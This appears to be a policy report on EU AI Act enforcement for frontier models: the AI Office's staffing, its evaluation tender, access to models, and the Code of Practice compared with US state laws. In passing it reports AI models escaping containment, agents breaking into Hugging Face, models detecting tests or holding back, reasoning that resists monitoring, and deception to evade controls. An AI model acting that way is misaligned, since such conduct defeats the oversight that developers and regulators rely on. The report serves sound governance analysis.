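For an unreleased model, the Commission has to rely on its own reading of the Act. Its guidelines say that a model's life begins with the main training run and includes everything the same company later does to it, before or after release. A mishap in testing would then fall within the life of a product the Act covers. Its *General FAQ* adds that a company can place a model on the market by using it internally, if that use is essential to a service it provides to others. But the guidelines also say that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, and a company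 facing a large fine has a strong reason to challenge the Commission's reading there.

The exemption may also be narrower than some researchers assume. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish models or code alongside their papers may be liable under the Act. It would be odd for the Act to cover a doctoral student's upload but not a frontier company's most hazardous experiments.

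The case has been slow. Five months after the break-in, the Commission was still reading the companies' answers, while AISI had already published its study of the Mythos 5 incident. Prosecuting two leading American companies also puts Europe at a disadvantage as a mediator and could lose it some goodwill in Washington. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) that the US administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests, as it had with the EU's rules for digital markets.

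### Waiting for Mythos

The EU's efforts to access Anthropic's Mythos models show how it obtains such access in practice. AISI tested the first of them, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, before August. Virkkunen said at the time that access would become mandatory, where necessary, once the AI Office's full powers took effect.

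Anthropic released the next model, Mythos 5, to a limited number of approved partners in June, and AISI was testing it by July. The Commission confirmed only on 10 September that ENISA had the model and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The EU waited three months for Mythos 5, counting from its release to partners, as Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) does. Counting from April, when AISI tested Mythos Preview, the delay was five months, which better describes how far the EU was behind Britain.

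The access came five weeks after the Commission gained its new powers, so the threat of compulsion may have helped. But the Commission's spokesman credited "constructive engagement", and OpenAI had already given ENISA its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. ENISA's job also differs from the AI Office's. It studies what such models mean for Europe's cyber defences, and its tests are not an Article 92 evaluation of whether Anthropic complies with the Act.

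The European Commission has concluded that it should not have to negotiate access each time. In its July 2026 *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it complained that companies outside Europe decide who gets the most capable cyber models, often without explaining how they decide. It promised a "European Blueprint" for access by the end of the year. The blueprint is to set out which European bodies should qualify, what security they need, and what to do if a company or foreign government withdraws access. It should also encourage developers to tell the EU early about planned limited releases.

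The blueprint will not create new obligations for developers, so it may shorten the next negotiation but won't guarantee the result. Its contingency plan is perhaps the most realistic part, since the US government could one day object to a release in Europe, and no European fine would change its position. The Commission also plans an EU evaluation capacity for 2027.

### What the EU may pass on

If the AI Office used its full powers and found that an American model gave real help to bioweapon makers, Article 78 would restrict what it could tell Beijing. The article obliges the Commission to protect trade secrets, intellectual property and public security in whatever it learns. Paragraph 5, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 78*, lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators in other countries only where necessary and where an agreement guarantees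 adequate confidentiality.

An agreement of that kind with China about American companies' models is hard to imagine, and Washington would surely object. The wording may make sharing difficult even with friendly governments, because it refers to "regulatory authorities" and neither AISI nor CAISI is a regulator. The EU might therefore find it easier to share a confidential file with a foreign ministry's licensing office than with AISI or CAISI, whose staff are best able to understand it.

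The Commission can make a conclusion known. Article 78 allows for warnings, and an order to take a model off the European market would be plain to see. In formal proceedings, the July 2026 regulation also lets the Commission disclose information that a company calls secret if there is an overriding interest. It must give the company a week to object and then a reasoned decision. A developer could presumably consent to disclosure, but relying on consent would give a company from one side a veto over the mediator's evidence.

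These routes are better suited to regulating a model than to settling a factual dispute between governments. B's government would learn that the Commission considers A's model dangerous and might learn some of the reasons, but it could not examine the tests. A finding of no danger would be even less useful, because the AI Office issues no market order when a model passes. The Office also cannot open an evaluation just because two governments ask for one. It needs one of the grounds in Article 92, although a bioweapon risk from a model on sale in Europe would very probably provide one.

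### Legal powers compared with voluntary testing

The EU and AISI each get earlier information at a different stage. The EU can learn that a large model is coming before training starts, and AISI has no such right. But AISI often sees a finished model before its release, when problems are still easy to fix. The EU's stronger powers are safest to use after release, and each request brings deadlines, replies and possibly lawsuits. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each new step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court. Developers would release and replace several generations of models in that time.

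The EU has deeper access than AISI on paper, but AISI has deeper access in practice. No public account suggests that the AI Office has yet demanded a developer's weights or employee-level access, whereas AISI already works with model versions that have no safeguards. This could change quickly, as the EU would learn a great deal about how useful its powers are from one well-chosen Article 92 evaluation.

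Compulsion is a good way to discover what a developer knew and when, because the prospect of a fine makes it risky for a company to lie about tests it has run. It is a poor way to find flaws the developer has missed. AISI found flaws in GPT-5's safeguards by attacking them, and no request for documents would have revealed flaws that OpenAI had not yet noticed. An Article 92 evaluation could find such flaws, but it would face the same problem of models recognising tests, even with the company's logs switched off to hide the test from the company.

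AISI is also freer to publish, as it showed when it released an unflattering result on GPT-6 Astra. The Commission has to weigh each disclosure against the company's business secrets and right to be heard. But its formal decisions have legal force, and the company can challenge them in court. A sceptical government might put some value on findings that have survived such a challenge.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) raises a further objection to relying on documents, even complete and honest ones, arguing that developers' safety reports present judgements as if they were technical facts. Its best example is OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI assumed that it could have done the task and chose not to, and so counted the refusal as a success.

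How evaluators count refusals can change a score greatly. If a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, tries and fails 30, and refuses 40, it scores 70% under OpenAI's rule, which counts refusals as successes. It scores 30% if refusals count as failures, and 50% if they are left out. OpenAI's choice is the cautious one, and the company disclosed it. But a regulator comparing this 70% with another company's 30% might conclude that one model was more than twice as dangerous, even though the two had behaved identically.

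Martino Lena's other example is harder to quantify. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become more difficult to monitor and released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's good behaviour. More testing expertise could not settle whether that was acceptable, because the answer depends on how much risk one is willing to take. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers make such choices and require them to explain each choice.

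The Office could start without waiting for a new list. Article 91 already lets it ask why a company counted refusals as it did, provided the answer bears on compliance. But the Office has to know to ask, and people usually learn that by running such tests themselves. This power is therefore more useful to a regulator with experienced evaluators than to one that mainly reads reports.

Defenders of compulsion can reply that companies may stop cooperating voluntarily. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, and a few days later promised to admit outside evaluators on a much larger scale. AISI did get a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic was free to make all three decisions, and AISI could do nothing about the first except complain. The AI Office, by contrast, has legal rights that do not depend on who runs Anthropic or who is US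 president.

This is a good argument for having the powers, but they are less permanent than they look. EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, and they could weaken it again under pressure from industry or Washington. A developer can also keep its best model out of Europe, or offer it only to a few partners elsewhere, which leaves the Commission little to compel. Developers give AISI access because they want its help, whereas the EU's access depends on their wanting to sell to European customers. The desire for customers is probably the more durable motive for ordinary commercial models, but it is weakest for a model like Mythos, which its developer hesitates to sell to anyone.

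## Who does the EU AI Office's technical work?

To use its legal powers well, the AI Office needs people who know what to ask developers and can judge the answers. About 40 people work in its safety unit. The Office also draws on a panel of outside scientists, the Commission's research service, and contractors who won parts of a tender worth about €9 million.

### The safety unit

When the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, the unit responsible for using them had 36 people, according to Stan. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times put the safety unit at about 40 in late September, so the unit may have grown slightly or the newspaper may have rounded up. AISI, which has no law to enforce, has more than 100 technical staff.

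The unit has a lot to do besides testing. If ten developers each released three models with systemic risk in a year, it would receive 30 risk assessments, more than one every two weeks. It also has to handle the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped models and supervise the contractors. The New York Times found that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement and that the Office was still building the necessary technical knowledge.

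Most of the public detail about the Office's hiring dates from 2025, when Transformer published *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Advertised salaries ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000, with very little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, thought this was good pay for almost any other sector but not enough to compete for AI experts. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year.

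Pay was only one reason the AI Office struggled to recruit. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The Commission can employ only EU citizens and faced informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, which further narrowed an already small pool of European specialists. Many of those specialists had moved to the United States or preferred London or Paris to Brussels. AISI could pay more than the usual British civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. It also started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office.

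Transformer nevertheless found that the Office had attracted some very good people. Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, was the safety unit's first member. Simon Möller came from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. At least two members of the AI Office went the other way and joined AISI in 2025. At the time, the Office had not yet found a head for the safety unit or a lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024.

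Outsiders have asked for a much larger team. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in late 2024 that the safety and compliance units together needed at least 200 people. In September 2026 he complained that enforcement was still "not on the level" he would like. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission for 160 people by 2030, according to a Czech news item, AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Growing from 36 to 160 would mean a net gain of about 30 people a year for four years. In 2025 the entire AI Office had just over 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year.

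AI Founders expects a team of 36 to enforce the Act selectively, mostly in response to complaints. That is a serious weakness in a regulator but less of one in a mediator, who usually handles one dispute at a time and needs deep knowledge of its subject. Forty people could investigate one model thoroughly if enough of them had the right background. But if the unit divided itself evenly among the five kinds of risk in its tender, each group would have eight people, and the unit's ability to mediate a dispute over a bioweapon would depend on whether any of those eight had run a laboratory trial.

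### Outside scientists and the Joint Research Centre

The AI Act gives the Office a Scientific Panel of about 60 independent experts, who took up their posts in June 2026. They do not represent an employer or a government. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but it does not have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer.

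So far the panel has mainly supplied questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel contributed to the requests the Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic after their models escaped. The Office asked the companies to list every case in which a model had escaped containment, explain whether any had affected the EU, and describe what they had changed since. The panel first met in person on 23 November, when its members were still deciding the scope of their first projects on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

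An alert from the panel may be the closest thing the EU has to a scientific warning issued without political approval. This could help in a dispute between governments, because a foreign ministry would find it harder to dismiss 60 named scientists than a Commission official. But the panel needs only grounds for suspicion to issue an alert, so an alert is much weaker evidence than a test result. The panel has no right of its own to test a closed model, so its members would have to rely on what the developer publishes, what the Office obtains, or what they can learn as ordinary customers.

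The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's research service, has worked more directly with the safety unit. In February 2026 nine people from the AI Office and two from the JRC published an article in the journal *Science*, which the Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026) summarises. Brauner and Grosse-Holz are among the authors. The article deals with a problem that every regulator of AI faces, which is how much testing it may reasonably demand. Its answer comes from proportionality, a principle of EU law by which a public authority may not impose a burden greater than its purpose justifies. Lawyers apply the principle in three steps, and the authors adapt each one to model evaluations:

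- **Suitability:** the evaluation must provide enough information about a specific risk.
- **Necessity:** among evaluations that provide similar information, there must be no alternative that is less intrusive or uses fewer resources.
- **Balancing:** the information must be worth the burden.

A regulator might want to know whether a model helps novices make a pathogen. A general biology quiz would probably fail the first step, because it reveals little about work at a laboratory bench. If a computer exercise in diagnosing failed experiments predicted practical success as well as a laboratory trial does, at a tenth of the cost, the trial would fail the second step. If the trial were much more informative, it would pass, and the regulator would decide in the third step whether the extra information justified the money and months of delay. The paper proposes that researchers who develop evaluations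 record how informative and how burdensome each one is, so that regulators can make these comparisons.

The method would help a mediator explain why it chose one test over another, though the third step would cause trouble between rivals, because a government that fears a foreign bioweapon has little reason to care how much the test costs the other side's company. The article is good evidence that the AI Office employs people who understand evaluation, but weaker evidence that they can carry out a difficult evaluation, because it is about choosing tests and does not report the results of testing a frontier model. Its authors wrote it in a personal capacity, so it does not commit the Commission.

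The JRC is also helping the cybersecurity agency ENISA build a secure testing platform, which the European Commission promised for the end of 2026 in its cybersecurity action plan. Users will mainly test whether AI can help defend infrastructure such as hospitals and power grids. They will pay their own costs and bring their own access keys to the models, so the platform gives nobody earlier or deeper access to a model. The Commission does not intend it for checking compliance with the AI Act.

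### The €9 million tender

The AI Office contracts out most of its specialised testing. It first announced a tender worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a listing of the contract notice from July 2025 on the Romanian procurement site licitatia.ro, gives the value as €9.33 million. The Commission divided the work into six lots that organisations could bid for separately. The lot values below date from the €9.08 million estimate, and the last column assumes that each contract runs for three years.

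| Lot | Subject | Planned value | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.80m | €0.60m |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2.00m | €0.67m |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.80m | €0.60m |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.20m | €0.40m |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.20m | €0.40m |
| 6 | Agentic evaluation interface | €1.08m | €0.36m |
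| | **Total** | **€9.08m** | **€3.03m** |

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice sets similar tasks for the first five lots. The contractor first holds workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause a particular kind of harm and how capable it would have to be before the Office should worry. The contractor then writes new tests and adapts public ones to fit that analysis. It also writes a standard procedure for using the tests and a template for reporting the results. The Office can order harder work as needed, including uplift studies and red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. The contractor also briefs the Office regularly on new models, incidents and testing methods.

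The Commission will keep the new tests private so that developers cannot train their models on the questions. The sixth lot pays for software, cloud infrastructure and methods for evaluating agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task over many steps. It supports the other five lots, because testing for cyber offence or loss of control often requires a simulated computer network for the model to act in.

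Two of the winners announced their contracts in February 2026. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in California, leads the CBRN lot. Its partners, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), are SecureBio, an American non-profit that specialises in biological threats, and SaferAI, a Paris group that works on AI governance and risk modelling. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group, is a subcontractor, along with two smaller firms, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, where it does red-teaming.

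The sociotechnical lot went to a more European team led by Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy that had already helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) lists the firm's collaborators as the Dutch applied research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit (also Dutch), the German consultancy WIK-Consult, a firm called Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Their work started in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028.

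Two of the six lots are too few to show how much of the tender went abroad. But the CBRN lot covers the subject of the hypothetical dispute between countries A and B, and only one of its three main partners is based in the EU. If the AI Office had to judge whether a Chinese model could help someone make a bioweapon, it would probably use biological tests written by an American organisation.

The €9.33 million tender comes to about €3.1 million a year over three years, or about €520,000 a year for each of its six lots. AISI's annual budget of £66 million (about €76 million at €1.15 to the pound) is roughly 24 times the tender's yearly total. This comparison overstates the gap, because AISI's budget also covers its own staff and research, while the AI Office pays its officials separately. Even so, the tender is too small to fund anything close to a second AISI.

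The CBRN lot has about €600,000 a year for six organisations. At €150,000 per specialist, including overheads, that would employ four people and leave nothing for laboratories or computing. The invented trial in the bioweapon dispute had 120 participants. Even at a modest €2,000 each, it would cost €240,000, or 40% of the lot's annual budget. The Office can therefore afford to write and run many computer-based tests but few laboratory trials. This is awkward because, in the two uplift studies from early 2026, the computer tests and the laboratory trial suggested different conclusions.

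Three years is also a long time in this field. Even at AISI's 2025 estimate of one doubling every eight months, the length of cyber tasks that models can finish alone would grow about 23-fold during the contracts. A test that was difficult when the contractor wrote it in 2026 may be too easy to be informative in 2027, and the contractor has to pay for a replacement out of the same fixed sum.

### Should a regulator hire its expertise?

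Contracting avoids the problems that made hiring so slow. The Commission could not have employed an American virologist as an official or paid her what she would earn elsewhere, but it can sign a contract with her organisation. The Commission published the contract notice in July 2025, took bids until late August, and had contractors at work by January 2026. That six-month process was no faster than hiring one official, but it brought in working teams from several organisations at once.

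Some of the skills are so rare that it would make little sense for every government to employ its own specialists. SecureBio has spent years writing tests of biological knowledge, including the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in a virology laboratory. In *SecureBio Selected to Develop Bio-Evals for the European Commission*, SecureBio (2026) says it will fit that test into the Office's framework, write new tests to fill the gaps, and measure how human experts perform on them.

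The British and American institutes also hire outside experts. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, a British procurement notice, records that AISI has hired outsiders to help test those capabilities. AISI also hired SaferAI to review its risk assessment methods, for about £64,000 according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Commissioned Review of AISI’s Risk Assessment Methodologies*. SecureBio had a contract with CAISI before it had one with the Commission. Contractors are therefore a normal part of this work, and the EU deserves credit for choosing some of the same ones.

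The difference is that AISI and CAISI have their own testers, who can check what a contractor delivers. A contractor can hand over a set of questions and a manual, but much of an evaluator's skill comes from having seen tests go wrong. An experienced tester notices when a low score means that the model lacked the right tools, or when a model seems to be holding back. If only the contractors learn this, the AI Office will have the tests after 2028 but may lack people who can interpret them. When reading a report, for instance, an official would need to spot how the contractor or developer chose to count a model's refusals.

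The risk-modelling workshops reduce this danger because officials take part and help decide what the tests are for. The Office could reduce it further by having its own staff sit with the contractors and rerun some tests, but a unit of 40 people with a law to enforce has little time for this.

Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid. Groups that test models well often work for developers too, since developers can give them access and money. If the Commission applies its independence criteria for formal evaluations strictly, it may lose the most experienced evaluators. If it is lenient, a developer will have grounds to challenge the evaluation in court.

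Ties to governments matter more for mediation. SecureBio works for both CAISI and the Commission, so an American and a European finding about the same model might rest on similar questions written by the same organisation. A mistake in those questions could mislead both bodies. This does not suggest that SecureBio would favour Washington, but Chinese officials who already distrust CAISI would have an easy reason to distrust the AI Office's result as well. American organisations also have to obey American law, so Washington might in principle use export controls to restrict what their staff tell Brussels about weapons.

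Some of this dependence is unavoidable for now. In its July 2026 action plan, the European Commission admitted that most of the leading organisations that test models for developers before release are based outside the EU, and said it was urgent to have some of that expertise inside. Limiting the tender to EU organisations would have looked better, but it might have produced worse biology tests.

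### Plans to bring more expertise into the EU

As the main remedy, the European Commission wants to set up an "EU evaluation capacity" for AI models in 2027 through a dedicated call. It must cover cybersecurity, where Europe has strong specialists, and the Commission expects it to detect early signs of risk in biotechnology and other fields. It would build on what member states have learned about evaluation and give the AI Office a European option when it needs outside testers.

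It would also work for developers. Signatories of the Code of Practice's safety chapter have to involve qualified independent evaluators in their testing and attach any reports from them to the Model Report. A developer could use the new body for this, and the AI Office would receive the results. This could give European testers access to models before release without the Commission having to compel anyone. But the body would be helping companies comply while also helping the regulator check whether they had complied. If companies paid a large share of its budget, it would have the same reason to go easy on them as any other consultant, so being based in Europe would not be enough to make it independent.

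The AI Office is developing a scoring system to judge the independence of third-party evaluators, organisations outside both the developer and the regulator that test models. In July 2026 it presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations, and in October it published a report on the discussion, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators will need to know the risk in question, be skilled in testing for it, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. The participants asked for clarifications and commented on how to score financial and managerial independence, and the Office says its views may still change.

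How the Office combines scores for qualifications and independence can change which group wins. Suppose one group scores 9 out of 10 for qualifications but 4 for independence, because it earns much of its income from developers, while a newer group scores 5 and 9. If the Office adds the two scores, the newer group wins by 14 to 13. If qualifications count double, the experienced group wins by 22 to 19. If the Office requires at least 5 on both, the experienced group is disqualified. A regulator in a hurry would be tempted to count qualifications double, but a mediator should probably prefer the minimum score, because a single obvious conflict of interest gives the losing side an excuse to reject everything.

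As the Commission describes them, the criteria cover independence from the developer but not independence from governments, which a mediator would also need. A group that did half its work for CAISI could get full marks for independence and still be useless in a dispute between Washington and Beijing. The Office could easily add a question about government contracts, and it would lose little by doing so even if nobody ever asked it to mediate.

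A more ambitious idea is embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The AI Office plans an online workshop on the subject for January 2027. In its *Call for participants*, the European Commission asks whether evaluators should see models that the developer uses only internally, the logs of how staff use them, and records of incidents. It also asks how long evaluators should stay, who should grade them, and when a developer may delay or black out parts of their report.

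This kind of access would help most with the problems that ordinary tests handle badly. Models can increasingly detect tests, but an evaluator who can read the logs of a company's daily work can see how a model behaves outside them. Such an evaluator might also have learned about the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic without waiting for the companies to disclose them. But people who spend months inside a company may come to see things its way. The Office is therefore considering rotating evaluators and requiring a cooling-off period before anyone moves between a developer and the team that examines it.

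The rules on publication could also be useful to a mediator. One of the Office's questions is whether a report should indicate both what the developer has blacked out and whether the missing material affects the conclusions. If it did, a government that cannot see a dangerous detail would still learn that the detail exists and how much the conclusions depend on it. Country B would want more than this in the bioweapon dispute, but it would learn more than it could from the verdict alone.

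Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed going further and placing EU safety teams inside the frontier companies. EU staff would then learn directly what contractors now learn for the EU. Lena agrees that access is necessary but doubts that it is enough, because companies would still decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing. A team inside the company could watch these decisions as they happen and might persuade the company to explain them, but it would have no agreed standard for judging them wrong.

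The proposal would also create political problems, because the US administration would be unlikely to welcome European officials in American companies' research laboratories. Chinese developers might object just as strongly, and a team that worked only in American companies would learn nothing about Chinese models. Staffing would also be difficult. Placing three people at each of five companies would take 15 of the safety unit's 40 staff. Unless the AI Office can hire much faster than it did in 2025, it would have to fill many of those places with contractors, and most of the experienced ones work outside the EU.

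## Can the EU code's safety chapter serve as a template elsewhere?

Europe could influence a US-China agreement without testing any models itself if both countries accepted European wording on how developers should test theirs. The best candidate for that wording is the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) calls the code the world's first major effort to translate high-level safety principles into practice.

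### One model, ten commitments

Suppose an American company has signed the safety chapter and is training a model that the AI Act will treat as posing systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for such a company. The company first writes a Safety and Security Framework explaining how it will assess risks, which results would make it add safeguards, and when it expects its models to reach the next level of danger. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

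Next, the company identifies the risks that Larch might pose. It has to think about harms as varied as lost privacy and damaged infrastructure, but every signatory must assess these four:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks:** the model makes such weapons much easier to build or use, or makes an attack much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
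- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large and sophisticated cyber attacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of whole populations or of important decision-makers.

For each risk, the company writes scenarios, such as a few people without laboratory training using Larch to grow a pathogen. The third commitment is to analyse each risk. The company gathers outside evidence, such as expert interviews and records of past incidents. It also evaluates Larch and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, either as a probability or in a word like "moderate". Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the scenario could. The chapter gives 20 business days as a reasonable minimum for most evaluations.

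Appendix 3.5 also requires independent external evaluators to test Larch. The company can do without them if Larch is no more dangerous than a model that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. After release, the company normally has to give independent evaluators free access to Larch, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and it can seldom delay the publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

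The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four risks, it defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that Larch has not reached. Suppose its next biological tier is the point where Larch doubles a novice's chance of finishing a laboratory task, and the company acts at a ratio of 1.7 to leave a safety margin. A large trial finds that 20% of novices finish without Larch and 30% with it, a ratio of 1.5, so the company goes ahead with its existing safeguards. At a ratio of 1.9, it would have had to strengthen them and reassess, or hold the model back.

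Under the fifth and sixth commitments, the safeguards must withstand attempts to get round them, and the company must protect Larch's parameters from theft. The chapter's standard outside attacker is a team of about ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. A foreign intelligence service could spend far more, and the chapter leaves the company to judge whether to expect an attack from one.

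By the day of release, the company normally gives the AI Office its Model Report. The report has to justify the decision to proceed, describe how the company scored each test, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official could therefore see whether the company had counted refusals as successes. The company usually has to update the report every six months while Larch is among its most capable models.

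The eighth commitment covers who inside the company is responsible for all this. The simplest way to comply is to have a board committee oversee the risk and an executive, such as the head of research, manage it. A different executive, with no responsibility for research or products, would monitor that work, and internal auditors would check it. In October 2026 the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* added a legal analysis and a detailed checklist for dividing up these roles, which it describes as the part of the commitment most in need of clarification. It also compares the rules with best practice in other safety-critical industries, so a country without the AI Act could reuse much of the report.

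If Larch causes a serious incident, the ninth commitment sets reporting deadlines that start when the company learns of its model's involvement. The company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own parameters out of the company. It has ten days to report a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

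The company keeps its technical documentation for at least ten years. It publishes summaries of its framework and Model Report, but only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### Who wrote the chapter and who signed it

The European Commission appointed three chairs and six vice-chairs to lead the drafting. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. The chairs were Matthias Samwald, the Canadian deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament. They worked for nine months and cut the text considerably towards the end, from 16 commitments for models with systemic risk in the third draft, released in March 2025 (European Commission, 2025), to ten in the final version.

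The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. The list is shorter than in September 2025, when Transformer counted 27 signatories. Who has signed matters more than how many, because the safety chapter applies only to the few companies that build the most advanced models. Most of the American companies in that group have signed.

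Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the code harmful to innovation and the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The Commission's list of signatories still doesn't include Meta or any Chinese developer. The Act still applies to these companies, but they have to show that they comply in some other way.

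### Three American laws compared

Three American states have passed laws that impose similar duties. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect partly in 2027 and partly in 2028. The law firm Wilson Sonsini has compared the three.

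| Duty | EU safety chapter | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main developers covered | Signatories with systemic-risk models, usually above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California |
| Safety framework | To the AI Office, unredacted | Public, with redactions | Public | Public, from 2028 |
| Report on each new model | To the AI Office | Public | Public | Public, with machine-readable risk summaries |
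| Outside checks | External evaluators test the model, with exceptions | Company discloses how far it used them | No audit | Yearly audit of the company's compliance, from 2028 |
| Risks from internal use | Part of the risk assessment | Summary to the state, normally every three months | As in California | As in California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

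A company could write much of this paperwork once and use it in all four places. The risks covered overlap less than the procedures do. California's law covers "catastrophic" risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon, a model escaping control, or a model committing a cyber attack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. The law therefore does not cover manipulation of voters. It apparently also does not cover a cyber attack in which a human criminal directs the model throughout, which is a central case for the EU chapter.

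The EU chapter and SB 53 also define reportable incidents differently. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody died or was injured. The EU chapter treats such a break-in as a serious cybersecurity breach that must be reported within five days, provided the AI Act covers models in testing at all. SB 53 probably would not require a report, because loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

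In Illinois, the auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework. The auditor does not have to test the model, so a company could pass by faithfully following a careless framework. The EU's rule on external evaluators would be more useful to a mediator in the bioweapon dispute, because it produces evidence about the model.

The American laws do better at making companies' safety frameworks public. The Chinese government can read the framework that a company publishes under California law, but the AI Office must keep the fuller version it receives confidential.

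### Copying or common ancestry?

The American states have copied each other. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that passed the state senate repeats almost word for word California's ten-point list of what a framework must cover. New York amended its law to match California's more closely, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

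There is much less evidence that any of them copied the EU. The California legislature gave a different source for its idea, writing in SB 53 that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice" and that the law would make reporting compulsory and consistent. California had also tried to require written safety protocols in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, two months before the EU published the first draft of its code. New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025, a month before the final code came out.

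A common source better explains the resemblance. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, define thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and stop developing or deploying a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Several already had such frameworks. The EU chapter uses the same elements but adds a regulator, deadlines and much more detail. It also refers companies to a report by the American think tank RAND for advice on protecting model parameters. Many of the chapter's ideas therefore came to Brussels from the United States.

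In August 2025, OpenAI urged California to build the EU code itself into state rules (OpenAI, 2025). A public letter from the company to the governor proposed treating companies that had signed the code as compliant with state requirements. California's SB 53 lets companies meet its incident-reporting duty through an equivalent federal standard, but not through the EU code.

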